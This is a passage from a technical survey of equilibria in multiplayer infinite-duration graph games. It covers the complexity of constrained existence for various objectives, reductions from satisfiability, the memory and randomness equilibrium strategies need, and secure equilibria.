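With win-or-lose payoffs, a profile passes this check exactly when it is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The problem then reduces to whether the automaton accepts any tree, which an algorithm can decide in exponential time. The newer method can use much smaller certificates because a requirement for a parity game takes only one bit per vertex, whereas the automaton has to process complete strategy profiles.

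Flesch and Predtetchinski's 2017 characterization is more general. It labels histories instead of vertices, so it does not need prefix-independence, and it covers all games with finitely many payoffs and Borel objectives. Each round uses the game of proposals and deviations to raise the labels. However, a round involves infinitely many such games, each possibly infinite, and the sequence of rounds may never end. Brice says that Flesch and Predtetchinski mainly wanted to prove that equilibria exist, so their method does not directly give an algorithm.

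When there are infinitely many payoffs, their procedure yields a set of plays that contains every subgame-perfect outcome. The set may also contain other plays, but each is the outcome of approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than an arbitrarily small amount by deviating. Brice and colleagues later showed that the set contains only subgame-perfect outcomes whenever the coalition always has a harshest rational punishment, and not just a sequence of ever harsher ones.

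In 2019, van den Bogaard, Brihaye, Bruyère, Goeminne and Raskin independently used a similar iteration for players who want to reach a goal as quickly as possible. Their labels give the number of moves within which the owner of a vertex insists on reaching the goal. Brice and colleagues added the idea of treating one round of the iteration as a function. An algorithm can then guess a fixed point of that function and check it, without computing every round.

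Noémie Meunier's 2016 doctoral thesis uses a method that avoids requirements, and Bruyère and colleagues extended it in 2026. Prover again proposes moves and Challenger may deviate, but Challenger now acts for all the players, and a single game decides whether a suitable equilibrium exists. Prover announces a payoff for each player at the start and a new set after every deviation, subject to limits on what the deviating player may gain. If the deviations stop, Prover wins when the play gives the announced payoffs. If two or more players deviate infinitely often, Prover wins, because an equilibrium only has to withstand deviations by one player. If exactly one player deviates infinitely often, Prover wins unless that player does better than the announced payoffs.

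This method works for any preferences over finitely many payoffs, even circular ones, where a player prefers *A* to *B*, *B* to *C* and *C* to *A*. Requirements cannot represent circular preferences, because the player has no least acceptable payoff.

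## The complexity of deciding which outcomes are possible

The constrained existence problem is to decide whether a game has an equilibrium in which certain players win and certain others lose, while the rest may do either. In the threat game, player 1 loses in some Nash equilibrium but in no subgame-perfect one. One can check this by hand in an arena with five vertices. Larger games take more work, and complexity theory classifies problems by how that work grows with the size of the game.

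- P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time.
- NP contains the problems in which every "yes" answer has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.
- coNP is the counterpart of NP for "no" answers.
- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Lance Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group is quick, so the problem is in NP, but nobody knows how to find one much faster than by trying every group.

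A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be reduced to it in polynomial time, and complete if it also belongs to the class. P lies inside both NP and coNP, which lie inside PSPACE. Most researchers believe that these classes all differ, but whether P equals NP was still unknown in December 2026.

### The results by objective

In the table, all players have the same type of objective, and the number of players may grow with the size of the game. The word "gap" marks a missing bound.

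| Objective | Nash | Weak subgame-perfect | Subgame-perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Safety | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Büchi | in P | in NP (gap: hardness) | in NP (gap: hardness) |
| Co-Büchi | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Parity | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Streett | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-hard (gap: upper bound) |
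| Rabin | NP-hard and coNP-hard | NP-complete | NP-hard and coNP-hard (gap: upper bound) |
| Muller | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard (gap: upper bound) |

In his 2008 paper, Ummels proved the Nash entries for Büchi, co-Büchi, parity and Streett objectives. The other Nash entries follow from short arguments about satisfiability and zero-sum games. Brihaye and colleagues proved all the entries in the weak column and transferred the results for reachability and safety to subgame-perfect equilibria.

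Grädel and Ummels proved in 2008 that deciding which outcomes are possible in subgame-perfect equilibria of parity games is NP-hard, and the negotiation algorithm of Brice and colleagues places the problem in NP. Brice also shows that it is NP-complete for co-Büchi games. Büchi games are a special case of parity games, so the problem is in NP for them too, but these hardness results do not cover them.

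The complexity also depends on how the input describes an objective. For weak equilibria with Muller objectives, the problem is P-complete if the input lists every winning set of vertices explicitly, according to Brihaye and colleagues. The NP-complete entry in the table is for Muller objectives defined in terms of colours, which can describe a huge number of vertex sets compactly.

### Turning a formula into a game

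Satisfiability is the standard NP-complete problem. A formula consists of clauses, each clause is a list of literals, and a literal is a variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some choice of truth values makes at least one literal true in every clause. The formula with the clauses "*x* or *y*" and "not *x*" is satisfiable, because we can make *x* false and *y* true.

A reduction turns each formula into a game that has a certain equilibrium exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The game has these players:

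- Player C owns a vertex for each clause and moves the token from there to one of the clause's literals. C wins every play.
- Each variable *x* has its own player, who owns the vertices for the literal "not *x*". From such a vertex, player *x* either lets the token go on to the next clause or moves it to a vertex *stop*, where it stays forever. Player *x* wins if the token visits vertices for the literal "*x*" only finitely often.
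- Player S wins only if the token reaches *stop*. S owns *stop* and the starting vertex, which leads to the first clause.

The vertices for "*x*" belong to C and lead only to the next clause. After the last clause, the token returns to the first. All the objectives are co-Büchi. In the long run, S has to avoid the clause vertices, and C has no vertices to avoid.

The example formula gives the following game.

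| Vertex | Owner | Edges to |
|---|---|---|
| *start* | S | *clause 1* |
| *clause 1* | C | *x*, *y* |
| *x* | C | *clause 2* |
| *y* | C | *clause 2* |
| *clause 2* | C | *not x* |
| *not x* | player *x* | *clause 1*, *stop* |
| *stop* | S | *stop* |

Suppose that C always moves from *clause 1* to *x* and that player *x* never moves to *stop*. Player *x* loses, but could win by moving to *stop*, so this is not an equilibrium. If C always moves to *y* instead, player *x* wins. Player *y* loses but owns no vertex, and S loses but never has a choice. This is an equilibrium in which S loses.

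In general, S loses in some equilibrium exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Suppose first that there is such an equilibrium, so the token goes round the clauses forever. Call a variable true if its player loses. From each clause, C moves to at least one literal infinitely often. If that literal is "*x*", player *x* loses, so *x* is true. If it is "not *x*", the play keeps visiting a vertex where player *x* could win by moving to *stop*. Player *x* must therefore win in the equilibrium, so *x* is false. Either way, the clause contains a true literal.

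Conversely, suppose that some truth values satisfy the formula. Let C always move to a true literal. Let player *x* move to *stop* if *x* is true and go on to the next clause if *x* is false. After any history that ends at a clause, the token goes round forever and S loses. The only other players who can lose are those of true variables, and the token never reaches their vertices. If a deviation by C brings the token to "not *x*" although *x* is true, player *x* wins by moving to *stop*. No player can gain by deviating after any history, so the profile is a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

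The reduction works for Nash, weak subgame-perfect and subgame-perfect equilibria, because every subgame-perfect equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the other two kinds, and the first half of the argument uses only a deviation at a single history. The problem is therefore NP-hard for co-Büchi objectives under all three concepts. The hardness extends to parity, Streett, Rabin and Muller objectives, which include co-Büchi objectives as special cases.

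### Nash equilibria with a fixed payoff vector

The difficulty in this game is choosing which variable players lose, since *n* variables allow 2ⁿ choices. If the payoff vector is fixed and the objectives are parity objectives, the problem for Nash equilibria is much easier. An algorithm solves one zero-sum game per losing player to find the vertices to remove, then searches the remaining vertices in three steps.

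1. Split the part of the graph that the token can still reach into regions in which it can get from every vertex to every other.
2. In each region, find the largest colour for each player. If its parity is wrong for some player, delete all vertices that have this colour for that player, and split the region again.
3. If the parity is right for every player, a loop through the whole region gives the desired payoff vector.

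The deletions do not rule out any suitable loop, because the deleted colour would be the largest on any loop that contained it. Each deletion removes at least one vertex, so the search takes polynomial time.

In the example, suppose that S and *y* should lose and C and *x* should win. Each loser can force a win only from *stop*, so the algorithm deletes that vertex. The remaining vertices apart from *start* form one region. The largest colour for player *x* in this region is 1, at the vertex *x*. Since 1 is odd, the algorithm deletes that vertex too. The remaining loop through *clause 1*, *y*, *clause 2* and *not x* gives every player the intended result.

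Büchi objectives remain easy even when the payoff vector is not fixed, because enlarging a loop never turns a winner into a loser. An algorithm can start with a whole region, treat the players who have no target vertex in it as losers, delete those players' winning regions, and repeat the calculation on what remains. Any smaller loop in the region would have at least the same losers, so the algorithm never has to choose which players lose. If the constraints require some players to lose, it deletes their winning regions at the start and keeps their target vertices out of the loops.

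With reachability objectives, deciding whether an equilibrium exists is hard even for a fixed payoff vector. Suppose that one player moves the token past the variables of a formula in turn, choosing "*x*" or "not *x*" for each. Each clause has a player who wins if the token visits one of its literals. Everyone can win exactly when the formula is satisfiable. If the clause players instead have the safety objective of avoiding these literals, they can all lose exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The clause players own no vertices, so no one can deviate profitably. Both problems are in NP because an algorithm can check a proposed lasso by solving simple zero-sum games.

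For Rabin and Muller objectives, even deciding whether a punishment works is hard. In a two-player game where player 2 wins every play, player 1 loses in some Nash equilibrium exactly when player 2 can force player 1 to lose from the start. Deciding whether player 1 can force a win is NP-complete for Rabin objectives and PSPACE-complete for Muller objectives with colours. The constrained existence problem is therefore coNP-hard for Rabin objectives and PSPACE-hard for Muller objectives. These bounds also hold for subgame-perfect equilibria, because player 2 still wins while punishing player 1.

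Weak equilibria avoid this difficulty because they only have to withstand finite deviations, so no punishment has to work against a player who deviates forever. This is why the problem for Muller objectives is NP-complete for weak equilibria but PSPACE-complete for Nash equilibria.

### Why subgame perfection makes checking harder

A small change to the game built from the formula shows that fixing the payoff vector does not help in the same way with subgame-perfect equilibria. Suppose S can move from the starting vertex either to the first clause, as before, or to a new vertex *out*, which belongs to C. If S moves to *out*, the token stays there forever, S loses, and everyone else wins.

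The play that goes to *out* is always a Nash equilibrium outcome, because the variable players can threaten never to move to *stop*. An algorithm confirms this by solving the coalition game against S.

For subgame-perfect equilibria, the threat must be credible. If the formula is satisfiable, the rest of the game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which S loses after entering, so S has no reason to enter. If it is not satisfiable, S wins in every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the rest of the game and will therefore enter. Deciding whether this one play is an outcome is thus as hard as satisfiability, even though the payoff vector is fixed.

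A requirement marks with a 1 each vertex whose owner insists on winning. The first round of negotiation gives 1 at every vertex except the starting vertex, where it gives 0. This requirement is a fixed point exactly when the formula is satisfiable, because only a play that lets every variable player with a requirement win can make S lose. Even checking whether a given requirement is a fixed point is therefore NP-hard, and Brice and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete.

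Deciding whether a requirement is the least fixed point means deciding whether it is a fixed point, which is in NP, and whether there is no smaller fixed point, which is in coNP. Brice and colleagues showed that the combined problem is complete for the class of problems that consist of one NP question and one coNP question.

With reachability objectives, subgame perfection raises the complexity from NP to PSPACE because which threats are credible depends on who has already won. A game based on quantified satisfiability, a standard PSPACE-complete problem, illustrates this. Players E and A each control some of a formula's variables and set them in a fixed order. E tries to make the formula true, and A tries to make it false.

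After the last variable, A picks a clause. The clause's player then moves the token to a vertex where E wins or to one where A wins. That player wins if the token has visited a true literal of the clause or ends at the vertex where A wins.

- If the clause is true, its player has already won and can let E win.
- If the clause is false, its player can win only by letting A win, and in a subgame-perfect equilibrium must do so.

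E therefore wins in some subgame-perfect equilibrium exactly when E can make the formula true whatever A does. A Nash equilibrium in which E wins is much easier to find. In its outcome, A picks a true clause, and all the clause players threaten to let E win if A picks a different one. This threat is not credible when it comes from the player of a false clause.

The game has only finitely many moves, so its weak and ordinary subgame-perfect equilibria coincide. For the other objectives, Brihaye and colleagues prove that the problem is in NP, using short descriptions of equilibria as witnesses. They note that reachability and safety objectives cannot have equally short witnesses unless NP equals PSPACE.

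### Few players and few colours

These hardness proofs use one player per variable or clause, but many practical games have only a few players. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if it can be solved in time polynomial in the input size, multiplied by a factor that depends only on some parameter. That factor may be very large, but it does not grow with the arena.

An algorithm can find the possible Nash equilibrium outcomes of a parity game by solving one zero-sum game per player and then running the loop search once for each payoff vector. The number of payoff vectors doubles with each added player, from 1,024 for ten players to more than a billion for thirty.

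Brihaye and colleagues showed that, for weak equilibria, the problem takes polynomial time for any fixed number of players, whichever omega-regular objectives they have. It is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of players alone for reachability, safety, Büchi, co-Büchi and parity objectives, while Rabin, Streett and Muller objectives require further parameters that describe the size of the objective. By contrast, the problem for Nash equilibria with Muller objectives is already PSPACE-hard with two players.

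For subgame-perfect equilibria in parity games, Brice and colleagues proved that the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of players and colours together. The number of colours is a parameter because their zero-sum game between Prover and Challenger combines the parity conditions of several players. Krishnendu Chatterjee, Thomas Henzinger and Nir Piterman proved in 2007 that deciding whether a player can win a zero-sum game is coNP-complete when that player must meet two parity conditions at once. The Prover and Challenger game has a more special form, so this does not prove that the dependence on colours is necessary.

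### Solving zero-sum parity games

The easy part of the Nash algorithm still needs a way to solve zero-sum parity games. This problem is in both NP and coNP, because an algorithm can check in polynomial time that a memoryless strategy for either player is winning. In 2017 Cristian Calude and four colleagues found a quasi-polynomial algorithm. For *n* vertices and *d* colours, it takes time roughly *n* raised to a power proportional to log *d*, which is slightly more than polynomial.

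Work in autumn 2026 placed the problem in P. Its first step is Marcin Jurdziński's classical reduction from parity games to mean-payoff games, in which one player tries to maximise the long-run average reward and the other tries to minimise it. In a game with *n* vertices, a vertex of colour *c* gets the reward (−*n*)ᶜ. With five vertices, the colours 0, 1, 2 and 3 get the rewards 1, −5, 25 and −125.

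Giving each vertex of colour *d* the reward (−*n*)ᵈ turns a parity game on *n* vertices into a mean-payoff game. Optimal play in both kinds of game needs no memory, so it ends in a cycle that visits each of its vertices once. Let *c* be the largest colour on this cycle. The cycle has at most *n* − 1 other vertices, and each has either colour *c* or a reward of size at most *n*ᶜ⁻¹. The smaller rewards together cannot outweigh *n*ᶜ, so the average reward is positive exactly when *c* is even. The rewards can be very large, but they have only polynomially many digits.

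*A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games with a Fixed Number* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) gives an algorithm that solves mean-payoff games without chance in polynomial time, however large the rewards are. The algorithm first solves games with discounted rewards. It keeps one memoryless strategy for each side and computes what each strategy guarantees against the best reply. The true value lies between these guarantees. Each round improves the strategies and at least halves the largest difference between the guarantees.

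Earlier bounds for such methods grew without limit as the discount factor approached 1. This was a serious problem for long-run averages, which correspond to discount factors extremely close to 1. Lu and colleagues show that all possible differences lie in a polynomial number of size ranges, regardless of the discount factor, so the difference reaches zero after polynomially many rounds. The algorithm then uses a discount factor so close to 1 that optimal strategies for the discounted game are also optimal for the long-run average. Because the discount factor does not need to be fixed, parity games are in P.

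The algorithm that Kalai reported in November 2026 is more general because it allows chance moves. The values of a discounted game are the fixed point of a contraction, a function that always brings two points closer together. A month before Kalai's report, Soleymani and Farina (2026) had explained in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* that an algorithm that approximates such fixed points in time polynomial in the dimension and in the number of digits of the accuracy and of the contraction factor would solve simple stochastic games. In these games, chance moves decide part of the path and one player tries to reach a target.

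Lu and colleagues prove that such an algorithm exists, using a construction from OpenAI's November 2026 work on linear programming. The reductions that Soleymani and Farina list then give polynomial-time algorithms for mean-payoff and parity games with chance moves as well. Berthon, Katoen and Zhou, in *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games*, give a one-step translation for the parity case.

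An earlier preprint, *Attractors Is All You Need* (van der Heijden, 2025), announced a polynomial-time algorithm for parity games that uses only attractors. Eleven months later, Soleymani and Farina still named only quasi-polynomial algorithms, so other researchers do not seem to consider the question settled. The 2026 result does not depend on this preprint.

This does not change any entry in the table. The NP-complete problems for parity games were known to be in NP before anyone could solve zero-sum parity games quickly, because a proof can include the coalitions' memoryless strategies. They are NP-hard by reduction from satisfiability, so a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them would prove that P equals NP. Weak equilibria do not involve zero-sum parity games.

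One can now decide in polynomial time whether a parity game has a Nash equilibrium with a given payoff vector, even with many players and many colours. If the payoff vector is not fixed, the running time still grows exponentially, but only with the number of players.

For larger numbers of players, NP-completeness need not rule out a practical method. Computational Complexity notes that satisfiability solvers could work well on the instances people care about even if P ≠ NP. Because the problems in the parity entries are in NP, one can translate each instance into a propositional formula of polynomial size and give it to such a solver. For reachability and safety objectives under subgame perfection, a translation of polynomial size exists only if NP equals PSPACE, so a solver for quantified Boolean formulas is the natural tool.

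## How much memory and randomness the strategies need

So far, a strategy could depend on the whole history of play. A program that plays for years cannot store a record that keeps growing, so it matters how simple equilibrium strategies can be.

A memoryless strategy depends only on the current vertex, and a finite-memory strategy also depends on the state of a Moore machine. Either kind can be pure, choosing one edge each time, or randomized, assigning a probability to each edge. Game theorists call memoryless strategies stationary, whether pure or randomized. When players randomize, each player's payoff is their probability of winning.

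Finite memory is always enough for omega-regular objectives. Brihaye and colleagues credit Ummels with proving that if some subgame-perfect equilibrium has a given payoff vector, a finite-memory one does too.

### Two things to remember

In a zero-sum parity game, the winning player needs no memory. Players in an equilibrium may still need some, because the agreed play may have to satisfy several objectives and because the right punishment depends on who deviated.

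Suppose player 1 owns a vertex *hub* and moves the token from there to *left* or *right*, from which it returns to *hub*. Player 1 wins if the token visits *left* infinitely often, and player 2 wins if it visits *right* infinitely often. By always moving left, player 1 wins and makes player 2 lose, so neither coalition game needs memory. Always moving left is also an equilibrium, with payoffs (1, 0). But for both players to win, player 1 has to use both edges infinitely often, which takes one bit of memory, as in the printer game.

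Player 1 can replace this bit by tossing a coin at every visit to *hub*, and the token then visits both *left* and *right* infinitely often with probability 1. Chatterjee, Luca de Alfaro and Thomas Henzinger proved in 2004 that stationary strategies are enough in zero-sum Muller games if every set that contains a winning set also wins. However, *Random Fruits on the Zielonka Tree* (Horn, 2009) shows that for each Muller condition, at least one of the two sides cannot save memory by randomizing.

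Randomization cannot replace the memory of who deviated. In the following game, the token never leaves *home*, *x2* or *x3* once it gets there. Player 1 wins if the token reaches *home*, player 2 if it reaches *x2*, and player 3 if it reaches *x3*.

| Vertex | Owner | Edges to |
|---|---|---|
| *u* | player 2 | *v*, *court* |
| *v* | player 3 | *home*, *court* |
| *court* | player 1 | *x2*, *x3* |

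The players can sustain the play from *u* through *v* to *home* if player 1 punishes whoever moves the token to *court*. Player 1 must then go to *x3* if player 2 deviated and to *x2* if player 3 did. Each punishment is a single fixed edge, but player 1 has to remember where the token came from. If player 1 instead moves to *x2* with the same probability *q* every time, player 2 wins with probability *q* by deviating, and player 3 with probability 1 − *q*. At least one of these probabilities is positive, so at least one of the two players gains by deviating, and no stationary equilibrium leads from *u* to *home* with certainty.

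Main (2023), in *Arena-independent Memory Bounds for Nash Equilibria in Reachability Games*, gives a four-player game in which memory is needed both because Player 1 has to punish the right player and because the agreed play has to pass through the same vertices in both directions to reach two goals.

### Ignoring harmless deviations

In the usual construction of a Nash equilibrium, all players follow a lasso and punish the first player to leave it. This takes one memory state for each position on the lasso and one for each player who might be punished. In a parity game with *n* vertices and *p* players, a lasso of at most (*p* + 1)*n* positions is enough, because the loop only has to visit, for each player, one vertex of the largest colour that player should see infinitely often.

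Main found that players need far less memory in reachability games, because they can ignore many deviations. The agreed play splits into pieces, each leading from one player's goal to the next. Each piece can be a path without repeated vertices, so the current vertex determines the next edge. If a losing player deviates to another vertex of the same piece, the others carry on from there, since that player has no goal on the piece and gains nothing.

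The others start punishing only when the token leaves the piece, and they stop if it returns. To know whom to punish, they remember which losing player moved last. A memory state therefore consists of the current piece and a losing player. That gives at most *p*² states for an arena of any size, even an infinite one. In Main's four-player game there are two pieces and two losers, so four states suffice.

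With safety objectives, the other players must keep punishing even if the token comes back, because the deviating player may have avoided a forbidden vertex in the meantime. The bound rises to *p*² + 2*p*, which still doesn't depend on the arena.

No such bound exists for Büchi objectives. In another of Main's examples, the token moves along a corridor of *k* rooms. In each room, player 2 either lets player 1 choose the next room or moves the token to *stop*, where both players lose. Player 1 can go one room further, stay, or return to any earlier room. Going further from the last room leads to *end*, where the token stays and only player 2 wins. Player 1 wins if the token remains in the rooms forever.

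If player 2 has only *k* memory states and the token gets to *end*, then player 2 was in the same memory state at two points on the way. Player 1 can repeat the stretch between these points forever, and player 2 will respond the same way each time. Player 1 wins by doing this, so the profile is not an equilibrium. With *k* + 1 states, player 2 can remember which room should come next and move to *stop* as soon as player 1 enters a different one. The arena has 2*k* + 2 vertices, so the memory player 2 needs grows with the size of the arena.

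### What subgame perfection adds

A Nash equilibrium needs only one punishment per player. A subgame-perfect equilibrium can take more memory because the players must also be ready for further deviations.

Parity objectives require moderately more memory. The certificates from the negotiation method contain a list of at most *n* lassos for each vertex whose owner accepts a loss. The players can use these certificates directly as strategies, with a position on a lasso as the memory state. Each lasso has at most *n*³ + 2*n*² positions, so about *n*⁵ states are enough.

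For reachability objectives, whether a threat is credible can depend on which players have already won, and there are 2ᵖ possible sets of winners. Main proved the Nash bounds in the first four rows of the table, and *On Relevant Equilibria in Reachability Games* gives the subgame-perfect bound for reachability. For safety, one applies the parity method to the product that records which players have already lost.

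| Objective of all players | States that suffice for Nash | States that suffice for subgame-perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | *p*² | of order *n*³ · *p* · 2³ᵖ |
| Safety | *p*² + 2*p* | polynomial in *n* · 2ᵖ |
| Büchi | *n* + *p*² + *p* | of order *n*⁵ |
| Co-Büchi | *n* + 2*p* | of order *n*⁵ |
| Parity | (*p* + 1)*n* + *p* | of order *n*⁵ |

The exponential growth for reachability is unavoidable if a particular player must win. An example is the earlier game in which players A and E set the variables of a formula, A picks a clause, and the clause's player lets either E or A win. Suppose that A first sets *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ, E then sets *y*₁, …, *y*ₖ, and the clauses require each *y*ᵢ to equal *x*ᵢ.

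In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the player of a false clause lets A win. So if E's strategy failed to copy some combination of A's choices, A could choose that combination, pick a false clause and win. To win, E must therefore copy all 2ᵏ combinations correctly, which takes a separate memory state for each. With *k* = 10 there are 22 players, and E needs at least 1,024 states.

In a Nash equilibrium, E can win without memory because the clause players can threaten to let E win whatever happens. Both players then make every variable false.

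Weak subgame-perfect equilibria follow the same pattern. According to Brihaye and colleagues, a polynomial number of memory states is enough for prefix-independent objectives, while their bound for reachability and safety is exponential.

### Equilibria without any memory

These bounds apply when certain players have to win. If any equilibrium will do, much simpler strategies are often enough. In *Simple Nash Equilibria for Qualitative Multiplayer Games*, Alluwaym, Main and Schewe (2026) prove that a stationary subgame-perfect equilibrium always exists if each player has a reachability objective, a safety objective or a Muller objective of a certain class. Different players may have different kinds of objectives.

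A Muller objective belongs to this class if, for each winning set of vertices, either all its supersets or all its subsets also win. Büchi and co-Büchi objectives belong to it, as do parity objectives with colours 0, 1 and 2. In the parity case, a set that contains colour 2 still wins if we add vertices, and a set that contains only colour 0 still wins if we remove some. Parity objectives with colours 1, 2 and 3 do not belong to the class in general. A set whose largest colour is 2 wins, but adding a vertex of colour 3 makes it lose, and so does keeping only its vertices of colour 1.

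The proof is an algorithm that fixes the strategies region by region, in polynomial time.

1. Find a closed region of undecided vertices, which the token cannot leave and in which it can get from every vertex to every other. If everyone there moves at random, the token visits the whole region infinitely often with probability 1.
2. Check whether some player loses in this way but could win by changing strategy alone. If so, that player can force a win from part of the region. Fix the player's winning edges there, delete the player's other edges there, and go back to step 1.
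3. If there is no such player, let everyone in the region move at random, and record who wins.
4. Work backwards from the decided vertices. If an edge leads to a decided vertex where its owner wins, the owner takes it. If the owner loses there, delete the edge, unless it is the only one left. In that case the owner takes it.
5. When no undecided vertex leads to a decided one, go back to step 1.

In the threat game, *s*, *x* and *y* are closed regions. Working backwards, the algorithm has player 2 move from *b* to *x*, and therefore has player 1 move from *a* to *b*. In the exit game, the algorithm deletes both exits, because each player loses by exiting. The token then moves back and forth between *p* and *q* forever and both players lose, although other memoryless subgame-perfect equilibria let one of them win.

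No player gains by deviating from a decided vertex, whatever the algorithm decides later. By step 2, a player who loses in a random region cannot win inside it. The player cannot win by leaving either, because step 4 deletes only edges to vertices from which the player loses.

Step 2 depends on the restriction to this class. If a player loses when the whole region recurs but wins when only some part of it does, then the player does not win on every superset of that part, so the restriction means the player must win on every subset of it. Later deletions can only shrink the set of vertices that recur, so the player keeps winning.

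### When randomness is unavoidable

The algorithm's random moves are sometimes necessary. In an example by Alluwaym and colleagues, six players sit in a circle, and whoever holds the token passes it to a neighbour. An odd-numbered player wins if the token is infinitely often more than one seat away, which is a Büchi objective. An even-numbered player wins if the token eventually stays within one seat, which is a co-Büchi objective.

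Suppose there were a pure memoryless subgame-perfect equilibrium. If all the odd players pass the token in the same direction, say 1 to 2, 3 to 4 and 5 to 6, then each even player wins only by passing it back. From player 1, the token then goes back and forth between players 1 and 2. But player 1 would win by passing it to player 6 instead, because players 5 and 6 would keep passing it to each other.

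Otherwise two odd players pass towards the same even player. Say players 1 and 3 pass to player 2, and player 5 passes to player 6. Player 6 wins only by passing back to player 5.

- If player 4 passes to player 3, player 5 would win by passing to player 4, because the token would end up with players 1, 2 and 3.
- If player 4 passes to player 5, then player 2 passes the token to either player 1 or player 3. Whichever of them gets it loses, and would win by passing it the other way.

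No pure memoryless equilibrium exists. If everyone tosses a coin, the odd players win with probability 1 and the even players cannot prevent it.

### When memory is unavoidable

Outside the class, even randomized strategies may need memory. Alluwaym and colleagues show this with a game in which player 1 chooses *a* or *b*, player 2 then chooses *c* or *d*, and so on forever.

| Vertices that recur | Winner |
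|---|---|
| *a* and *c*, or *b* and *d* | player 1 |
| *a* and *d*, or *b* and *c* | player 2 |
| three of the four | the player who uses only one choice |
| all four | nobody |

No pair of memoryless strategies is a Nash equilibrium in this game. If both strategies are pure, one player loses and would win by switching to the other choice. If only one player randomizes, that player loses but would win with the right pure choice. If both randomize, both lose, and either would win by settling on one choice.

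One bit of memory per player is enough. Suppose player 2 answers *a* with *d* and *b* with *c*, and player 1 answers *c* with *a* and *d* with *b*. The play then visits all four vertices infinitely often, and both players lose. Neither player can win by changing strategy alone.

For player 1, the set {*a*, *c*, *d*} wins, but it loses if we add *b* or remove *c*. Every Muller objective outside the theorem's class has a winning set between a smaller and a larger losing set. Andrzej Mostowski's hierarchy sorts Muller objectives by how often a growing set can alternate between winning and losing. Every class in it beyond the theorem's includes objectives like those in the example, so memoryless equilibria may fail to exist in all of these classes. The example does not settle whether memoryless equilibria always exist for parity objectives with the colours 1, 2 and 3. Under a parity objective,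 the union of two winning sets always wins, but in the example {*a*, *c*} and {*b*, *d*} both win for player 1 and their union loses.

Pure memoryless subgame-perfect equilibria exist in reachability and safety games if the token stays forever at any goal or forbidden vertex it reaches. In 2022, Athanasios Kehagias proved the corresponding result for Nash equilibria with a fixed-point theorem that does not construct the equilibrium. With a small change, the new algorithm computes one. It is still open whether games with only reachability objectives, or only safety objectives, always have pure memoryless equilibria.

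## Preferences finer than winning and losing

So far, every player has had a single objective, and all winning plays have been equally good for that player. Many goals can be met in part. Suppose a dam operator has three objectives: the dam never floods, it eventually meets every power request, and the river below it gets fresh water infinitely often. Each play gives the operator a list of three bits, with a 1 for each objective the play meets and a 0 for each it misses.

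The operator can compare these lists in several ways.

- In the lexicographic order, the most important objective decides, and the next one matters only in a tie. A play that only avoids floods, with results (1, 0, 0), is better than one that meets only the other two objectives, with results (0, 1, 1).
- In the counting order, the number of objectives met decides, so (0, 1, 1) is better than (1, 0, 0).
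- In the component-wise order, a play is better only if it meets every objective that the other play meets and at least one more. Neither of the two plays is then better than the other.

Each preference order sorts the plays into finitely many classes. For any class, the plays at least as good as those in it form an omega-regular set, because one automaton can check several omega-regular objectives together. A player who wants a play at least this good therefore has an ordinary win-or-lose objective.

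### Secure equilibrium

A player may also care about what happens to the others. In 2006 Krishnendu Chatterjee, Thomas Henzinger and Marcin Jurdziński introduced secure equilibrium for players whose first priority is to win and whose second is for the others to lose. With two players, player 1 ranks the payoff vectors, from worst to best, as (0, 1), (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, 0), and player 2 ranks them as (1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1). A secure equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium for players with these preferences.

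In the threat game, this changes the second row of the table of four profiles.

| Player 1 at *a* | Player 2 at *b* | Payoffs | Who gains by changing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| to *s* | to *x* | (0, 1) | player 1, by moving to *b* and winning |
| to *s* | to *y* | (0, 1) | player 1, by moving to *b* and making player 2 lose |
| to *b* | to *x* | (1, 1) | nobody |
| to *b* | to *y* | (0, 0) | player 2, by moving to *x* and winning |

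Player 2's threat no longer keeps player 1 at *s*, because player 1 loses either way and prefers that player 2 lose too. Subgame perfection also rules out the play that ends in *s*, but it does so because player 2 would not carry out the threat.

The two concepts give different results if the payoffs at *x* are (1, 0). The play that ends in *s* is then subgame-perfect, because player 2 loses at *b* in any case and so loses nothing by punishing. Under secure preferences, player 2 strictly prefers to punish, but player 1 prefers being punished to letting player 2 win at *s*. The only secure equilibrium therefore ends in *y*, where both lose.

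The exit game has a similar result. A player who exits loses and lets the other win, which is the worst payoff vector for that player, so nobody exits. Every play of this game is a subgame-perfect outcome, but only the standoff is a secure outcome.

Brihaye, Bruyère and colleagues (2012), in *On (Subgame Perfect) Secure Equilibrium in Quantitative Reachability Games*, describe a secure equilibrium as a contract: if one player deviates selfishly, the players who keep to the contract are no worse off. This description is exact for two players. With more players, their definition counts harm to others as an advantage only if no other player benefits, so it does not rule out a deviation that harms player 2 and helps player 3.

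Brice studies strong secure equilibria, a stricter concept without this gap, in which no group of players can harm someone else without also harming one of its own members. Brice proposes them as a model of safe protocols among agents who do not trust each other. For parity games, the constrained existence problem is PSPACE-complete for strong secure equilibria and NP-complete for Nash equilibria.

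### One automaton for two plays

A player who wants to reach a goal as soon as possible ranks plays by arrival time, which gives infinitely many classes. Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin (2025) cover such preferences too in *Games with ω-Automatic Preference Relations*. They call a preference ω-automatic if there is a deterministic parity automaton that reads two plays, one vertex of each per step, and accepts exactly when the player prefers the second play to the first.

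For early arrival, three states are enough. The automaton stays in its initial state until a play reaches the goal. If only the second play has arrived at that point, the automaton moves to an accepting state. If the first play has arrived, alone or together with the second, it moves to a rejecting state. It also rejects if neither play ever arrives. The automaton can compare infinitely many arrival times because it never has to count moves.

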